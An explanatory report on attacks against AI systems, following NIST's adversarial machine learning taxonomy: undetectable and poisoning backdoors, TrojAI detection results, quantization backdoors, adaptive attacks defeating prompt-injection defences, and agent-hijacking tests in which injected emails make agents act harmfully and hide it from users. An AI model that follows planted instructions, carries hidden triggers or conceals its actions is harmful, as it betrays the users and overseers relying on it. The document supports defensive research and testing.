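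Their first construction works for any model. The firm adds a component that checks whether the small details of an application contain a valid digital signature, and changes the model's answer if they do. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the key, so the bank could test the model for years without finding an input that triggers the backdoor. The backdoor stays hidden only if the bank can't look inside the model.

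The second construction protects the firm even if the bank has all the weights and training data. It applies to certain simple networks that start from random numbers. The firm follows the agreed training procedure but draws those numbers from a rigged source. To distinguish the rigged numbers from ordinary random ones, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

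In both the 2024 and 2025 editions, NIST wrongly described these backdoors as "information-theoretically undetectable", which would mean that even unlimited computing power couldn't reveal them. Goldwasser and colleagues proved only that an observer with limited computing power can't detect them.

Four years later, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gave a result closer to NIST's description. The backdoor is a secret change that barely affects the model's output when added to an input, so anyone who knows it can create two different inputs with almost the same output. Such changes also exist for networks of this type without a backdoor, so finding one by brute force wouldn't prove tampering. Even with unlimited computing power, an observer could identify backdoored models only slightly better than by guessing. The proof covers networks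 whose first layer is a fixed random compression of the input and whose later layers don't stretch or shrink differences too much.

NIST was right to add "if proven practical". *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the 2022 proof for a fully visible model covers only networks with a single layer of random weights. Another group extended the idea to language models, but the cryptographic technique it used is still far too inefficient to use in practice. Bogdanov and colleagues add that the key in one of the 2022 constructions gives its owner no real advantage, because an outsider can efficiently find even stronger adversarial examples without it.

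In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. To plant one, the attacker needs a training procedure that learns from those examples which inputs count as triggers. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot plant a backdoor whose rule is too hard for the defender to learn. However, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and Kaneko's theorem doesn't provide a way to find them.

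A defender may not have to find a backdoor to remove its effect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. Suppose a program adds numbers on a ten-digit dial, where 9 + 1 gives 0, but answers 15% of questions wrong. To compute 3 + 4 safely, the defender picks a random number, say 8, and asks for 3 + 8, which is 1, and 4 − 8, which is 6, then for 1 + 6, which is 7. Each round asks three questions, so it fails at most about 45% of the time, and a majority vote over many rounds is almost certain to be right. An attacker gains nothing by corrupting the answer to 3 + 4, because the defender asks randomly chosen questions instead.

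The method works because the defender can use addition to rebuild one answer from the answers to random questions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers nearly follow certain simple mathematical functions, including linear ones. Nobody knows of a comparable rule for recognising photographs or writing code.

### What the TrojAI programme found

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, launched TrojAI, according to the programme's final report by Reese and colleagues. Both NIST editions wrongly describe it as a joint creation of NIST and DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. IARPA announced the programme in 2019 and started work in 2020. NIST was one of the testing partners and hosted the public leaderboard. Research teams submitted detectors, and the testers ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored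 models.

Two approaches to detecting backdoors worked best. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters. It is fast and works well on small models if the defender has similar models for comparison, but the traces of a backdoor get lost in large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. It was arguably more successful, especially on larger models, but it needs much more computation.

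Detectors that scored well on the leaderboard did not always do as well on other backdoors. In a round with language models, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, the best detector from each of four teams separated clean and backdoored models perfectly. When evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst did little better than chance. This was a small test, and in an earlier round on question answering most detectors lost very little accuracy. Still, an unreliable backdoor may be good enough for an attacker who can try it many times.

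The teams also encountered what Reese and colleagues call natural Trojans. A clean model may learn a false shortcut, for example that a grassy background means a cow, and an attacker can exploit the shortcut like a planted trigger. Such models caused false alarms. The alarm may be justified for a user who only wants to know whether a model is safe, but it doesn't prove that someone sabotaged the model.

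Removing backdoors remains an unsolved problem. TrojAI's methods could make a backdoor less effective while preserving most of a model's accuracy, but they couldn't guarantee its complete removal. The programme also didn't cover models with more than 7 billion parameters, advanced reasoning models or agents. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" because the number of possible text triggers makes the traditional search infeasible. They recommend several layers of protection, including checks on the origin of data and models, filters during use and continuous monitoring. NIST likewise advised organisations in 2024 to control who has access to a model throughout its life and to vet outside components.

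### Open and closed models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. In 2024 NIST asked whether such models "should be allowed". It listed wider access to AI, fairer competition and reproducible scientific results as benefits. As a drawback, it noted how easily researchers had turned open models to purposes their developers never intended.

NIST offered two precedents for open models without choosing between them. Society has accepted public access to strong cryptographic algorithms even though criminals can use them, but it has judged uncontrolled genetic engineering too risky for open access. Neither comparison fits well. Publishing an encryption algorithm doesn't reveal anyone's key, while publishing a model gives users its full capability and a chance to train away its safeguards. Governments can control the materials and equipment a genetic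 engineering laboratory needs, but a model's weights are easy to copy and nobody can recall the copies.

NIST wanted the question of open models settled before models became so powerful that it was moot. It removed the question and its heading from the 2025 edition. In July 2025, the White House encouraged open models in *America's AI Action Plan* but left the decision to release one to its developer. It argued that open models free start-ups from depending on a single supplier and let organisations process sensitive data without sending it to an outside company, and that academics need models they can examine.

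Security research supports the last point. TrojAI could begin its work on large language models only after Meta released the weights of LLaMA in 2023, and Kaneko's defence assumes full access to the weights. Reese and colleagues also warn that users of open models have little or no control over how the developers trained them. They add that commercial models are also at risk, and a customer of a closed model can inspect even less.

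### Quantized models

Models usually store each parameter as a 32-bit number during development. Quantization replaces these with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, so the model needs less memory and can run on devices such as phones. NIST warned in 2024 that a quantized model inherits the weaknesses of the original and that rounding errors can make it less robust.

Safety tests of the original model may not apply to the compressed version. Suppose, as a toy example, that a model has three parameters and refuses a dangerous request if they add up to more than 1. If each parameter is 0.4, the sum is 1.2 and the model refuses. Rounding to whole numbers turns all three into 0, so the compressed model complies.

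An attacker can cause this deliberately. Any value between −0.5 and 0.5 rounds to 0, so the attacker can adjust the original model without changing the compressed version. The attacker makes a model that misbehaves when compressed, then retrains the full-precision version to behave well while keeping every parameter within the range that rounds to the same value. Real quantization rounds much more finely, so each parameter can change less, but a language model has billions of parameters to adjust.

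Egashira and colleagues demonstrated such an attack in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). Their models seemed harmless at full precision but could, for instance, write insecure code once compressed with widely used methods. NIST added a result of this kind to the 2025 edition and warned that such an attack could trick users into deploying a malicious model. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira and colleagues extended the attack to GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers. GGUF's more complicated rounding had seemed to offer some protection.

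Anyone who checks a model before use should therefore test the exact compressed version that will run. This defeats an attacker who relies on the full-precision model passing the tests, but tests of either version could still miss a backdoor with a secret trigger.

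## From the March 2025 edition to the November 2026 draft: evaluation, risk management and agents

NIST divided the closing section of the 2025 edition into two parts. "Key Challenges" covers three problems that make all the others harder to solve: trade-offs between desirable qualities, theoretical limits on robustness, and evaluation. "Discussion" covers six topics: the scale of training data, the supply chain, multimodal models, quantized models, risk management, and how adversarial machine learning relates to other characteristics of AI systems. The headings on evaluation, risk management and other characteristics were new.

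### The privacy questions that left the list

Besides the heading on open and closed models, the 2025 list lacks three questions about privacy attacks that NIST had asked in March 2023:

1. How can developers best stop attackers from exploiting training data that a model has memorised, as models grow and take in more data?
2. How can they stop attackers from working out whether a record was in the training set, or from inferring other properties of that set?
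3. How can they protect a model's secret weights from attackers who reconstruct them mathematically from its answers, or from side channels such as the hardware's electromagnetic signals?

NIST asked these questions because it had found many kinds of privacy attack and few reliable defences, though it added that some of the attacks were not practical enough to threaten real systems. On the third question, it pointed out that limiting queries achieves little if people can use a model anonymously.

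The best-developed defence, differential privacy, covers only part of the list. It adds random noise to a computation so that no single record has much influence on the result. In its original form, it has one parameter, ε, and guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, and an attacker who studies the trained model learns very little about whether a given patient's record was in the data. This protects against membership inference and limits memorisation. It doesn't stop anyone from copying the model, and it doesn't hide properties of the whole dataset, such as the proportion of patients who smoke, because these hardly depend on any one record.

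A small ε also requires a lot of noise, which makes a model less accurate, so practitioners often choose large values. The 2020 US census release used ε = 19.61, which corresponds to a factor of more than 300 million and in theory rules out almost nothing. The real leakage may be much smaller, because the guarantee covers the worst case. Researchers estimate the real leakage by attacking the finished model. The 2025 edition still classifies privacy attacks, but its list of challenges mentions privacy only as a quality that can conflict with fairness.

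### Evaluating defences

NIST's coverage of evaluation began as one paragraph in the March 2023 draft. NIST wrote that the field lacked reliable benchmarks and that results from different papers were "routinely incomparable" because researchers used different assumptions and methods. For example, suppose one team's image classifier is right on 60% of attacked images and another team's is right on 50%. If the first team let the attacker change each colour value by 4 levels and the second allowed 8, the second classifier may well be more robust.

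The 2025 edition kept this paragraph and added two requirements. Researchers who propose a defence should also try to break it, because its value depends on how well it withstands attacks that nobody has thought of yet. NIST observed that new defences often look very powerful until someone tries a different type of attack. Researchers should also measure accuracy, robustness and other qualities together, and use the Pareto front to compare defences. Both requirements make research slower and more expensive.

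Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed how large the difference can be in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 published defences for language models, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. The original tests had mostly used fixed collections of known attacks, or generic automated attacks with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence and improved them over many rounds. They used four methods: calculating changes from the model's gradients, training a second language model to write attacks, evolving attacks through repeated mutation and selection, and having people write attacks in an online competition with more than 500 participants.

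| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text in a prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | All cases tested |
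| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | All cases tested |
| MELON | Runs the model again on a different task and compares its actions | 95% |

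The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. MetaSecAlign, for example, had let through 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues had no common test for all of them and mostly followed each original paper's procedure, so the figures in the table can't be used to rank the defences.

Attackers can bypass the MELON defence more often when they know how it works. MELON runs the model once on the user's request and once on a harmless request to summarise the same material. If both runs try to take the same action, such as sending an email, the instruction probably came from the material and not from the user. An automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this check, and 95% of the time with full details of the method.

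On a selected set of cases, the human competitors succeeded every time and the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The human figure pools the efforts of many people, so a typical person might not be able to break every defence. Still, a developer who runs only automated tests will miss attacks that people can find. Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attacks plenty of computing power and, when they tested the detectors, access to each detector's confidence score. They were testing whether a defence could be broken, and did not measure the resources a real attacker would need to break it.

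Apruzzese and colleagues had already objected to this emphasis in a 2023 paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", which argued that real attackers rarely use the methods that researchers study. Hyrum Anderson, one of the paper's co-authors, later co-wrote NIST's 2024 edition. The phishers in the paper's data used no optimisation. If they are typical, a company that spends its budget on defences against optimised attacks may be neglecting the simple tricks it will face.

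Nasr and colleagues don't address that paper, but their account of the field contains a reply. In computer security, a system counts as robust only if the strongest attackers can't reliably defeat it, even when they know its design. Testing a defence against today's typical attacker is weak evidence of how well it will work once it is in use and people have a reason to study it. Nasr and colleagues also agree with part of the objection. They found gradient methods unreliable against language models and note that experts working by trial and error routinely do better, so the most dangerous attackers of these models may be those who don't compute gradients.

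The remaining disagreement is about what a test is for. A firm that filters millions of phishing pages wants to know how many will get through next month, so it should test against the tricks phishers use. A bank that lets an AI system make payments needs to know what a single determined thief could do, which it can't learn from an average over ordinary attackers.

### From chatbots to agents

The last heading in the March 2023 draft was "Beyond Models and Data". Under it, NIST pointed out that a chatbot has other components besides its language model, such as one that works out what the user wants. An attacker who interfered with that component could change the subject of a conversation without the user noticing, and the chatbot might then give harmful advice. NIST concluded that nobody should use chatbots where people need to place a high degree of trust in the information.

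Two years later, developers were giving language models tools, such as web browsers and the ability to run code, so a successful prompt injection could make a model take unwanted actions as well as give bad advice. NIST moved the subject from the closing list to the chapter on generative AI, with a short section on agents. Because no existing defence stops every prompt injection, NIST suggested that designers assume an injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted material. They can then limit the damage, for example by using several models with different permissions or letting a model reach untrusted material only through a well-defined interface.

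An email assistant could use one model to read incoming messages and another to send email. The first model can't send anything, and it can pass on only a date, a sender and a category from a fixed list. The second model receives only those three items. A message that tells the assistant to forward the user's files may fool the first model, but the instruction can't reach the second. The attacker could still make the first model report a wrong date. The assistant would also be less useful, because it couldn't answer questions that those three items don't cover.

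In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes its tests of agent hijacking. NIST uses this term for attacks in which an indirect prompt injection makes an agent carry out an attacker's task. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich in which an agent encounters a malicious instruction while doing a legitimate task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks.

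The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. CAISI's staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in one simulated workplace. On other tasks from the same workplace, the new attacks succeeded in 81% of cases. They also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about an agent's environment. NIST released the extended test code as *AgentDojo-Inspect*.

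CAISI also tested repeated attacks. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so an attack that fails once may work later. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% with 25 attempts. If every attack had a 57% chance per attempt, success within 25 attempts would be practically certain. Even a 5% chance per attempt would give 72%. The average therefore combines attacks that nearly always work eventually with others that almost never do.

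The average also doesn't reflect how much harm each task would cause. The five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program was easy, and it was serious because it could give the attacker a way into the user's computer.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report a much larger test, a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Maia Hamin and Xander Davies, who also co-wrote NIST's report, took part in the research, along with staff of several companies whose models were tested. The competition had 41 scenarios in which agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. To win, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any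 sign of it out of the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a fake marketing message makes the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against each model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

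These rates aren't directly comparable with the much higher 81% in CAISI's test. CAISI selected its strongest attack and counted how often it worked, while Dziemian and colleagues counted every attempt, including beginners' efforts and early drafts of attacks that later succeeded. They call their results an upper bound on the vulnerability of agents in a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers often lack this information. This is reasonable with respect to information, but a professional attacker may be much more skilled than the average participant, and a few participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes.

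Attackers can also reuse a successful attack on other models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks which beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A test that reuses attacks collected from a weak model can therefore make a stronger model look safer than it is. Gray Swan has run new rounds of the competition, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the safety testing of a model from the company Reflection.

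Many companies now share NIST's assumption that a model can be subverted. The Technology Policy Institute (2026), a think tank, summarised the responses to a NIST request for information about agent security. Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike wanted at least one layer of deterministic enforcement outside the model. Such a layer is an ordinary program that applies fixed rules, for example that an agent may pay only suppliers on an approved list, and the text of an email cannot override them. Other respondents, including Okta and Cloudflare, wanted each agent to have its own verifiable identity, with limited permissions that an organisation can withdraw quickly and automatically.

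Fixed rules work best when the agent never needs to take the harmful action. Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose actions close to the agent's normal work. An email assistant has to be able to mark messages as read, so a rule against this would prevent the attack on the contract deadline but also make the assistant less useful.

### Risk management and ordinary cybersecurity

NIST's taxonomy deliberately leaves open how an organisation should decide whether to use an AI system, given the known attacks and the limits of the defences. The 2025 edition explains that this decision is difficult because many mitigations have worked in tests but come with no guarantee. NIST also interprets the theoretical results on filters and alignment as evidence that some attacks will always remain possible.

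It still considers adversarial testing useful. Fixing the weaknesses that testers find leaves attackers with fewer routes, and those that remain may require more effort or skill than most attackers can manage. By this standard, a defence can be worthwhile even if it's breakable. Nasr and colleagues apply a stricter standard, under which a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day doesn't offer the kind of security that cryptography does. They still recommend keeping detectors as one layer of protection, because detectors stop unsophisticated attackers. Needing a day of computing might deter someone who wants a discount from a shop's chatbot, but not someone who is after a company's payroll.

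Testing covers only the attacks that testers tried. NIST therefore advises organisations to consider measures beyond testing if their models have potentially harmful capabilities or if they trust a model in a high-stakes setting. The passage doesn't list those measures, but separate permissions for agents would qualify, as would continuous monitoring, which NIST promoted in June 2026 on the basis of Vassilev's proof.

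Many of the remaining measures come from ordinary cybersecurity. In the last of its six discussion topics, NIST wrote that securing an AI system requires both the mitigations in its report and established practices for secure software, and that some risks may belong to neither field. It also wrote that adversarial machine learning is not a complete solution to safety or any other desirable characteristic, and is not a subset of one. Even if a hospital's diagnostic model resisted every adversarial image, a thief with a stolen password could still copy the patient data on its server, and the model could still misdiagnose a rare disease with no attacker involved.

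NIST has since begun to connect the two fields in practical guidance. The *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (NIST, 2025), a preliminary draft from December, organises advice on AI under the headings of the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, the agency's general guide to managing cyber risk. In slides for a working session in May 2026, NIST (2026) outlined a method for organisations that use predictive AI. They describe how they use the system, identify the relevant attacks and mitigations in the 2025 edition, which serves here as the common language it was intended to be, and manage the risk with controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy safeguards. The method treats a model that works on a company's own data separately from one that accepts input from the public, because outsiders can access the public-facing model much more easily.

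### The November 2026 draft

The 2025 edition had two paragraphs on agents, in which NIST said research on their security was in its early stages. The 2026 draft concentrates on agents and, according to NIST's announcement, has a separate index of attacks on agentic systems alongside the general one. Readers can use both indexes to navigate the document and refer to individual attacks precisely, which could help companies and testers describe the same hijacking technique in the same way. The draft also identifies current challenges in the life cycle of AI systems and describes ways to manage the consequences of attacks.

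The "super intelligence" label doesn't limit the draft to hypothetical machines smarter than people. The catalogue entry under Hamin's name still includes "artificial intelligence" and "chatbot" in its keywords, and NIST has changed its vocabulary elsewhere too. Its *Super intelligence* (2017), a general topic page updated in September 2026, covers research, testing, guidelines and standards, and its illustration has icons for health, energy and cars.
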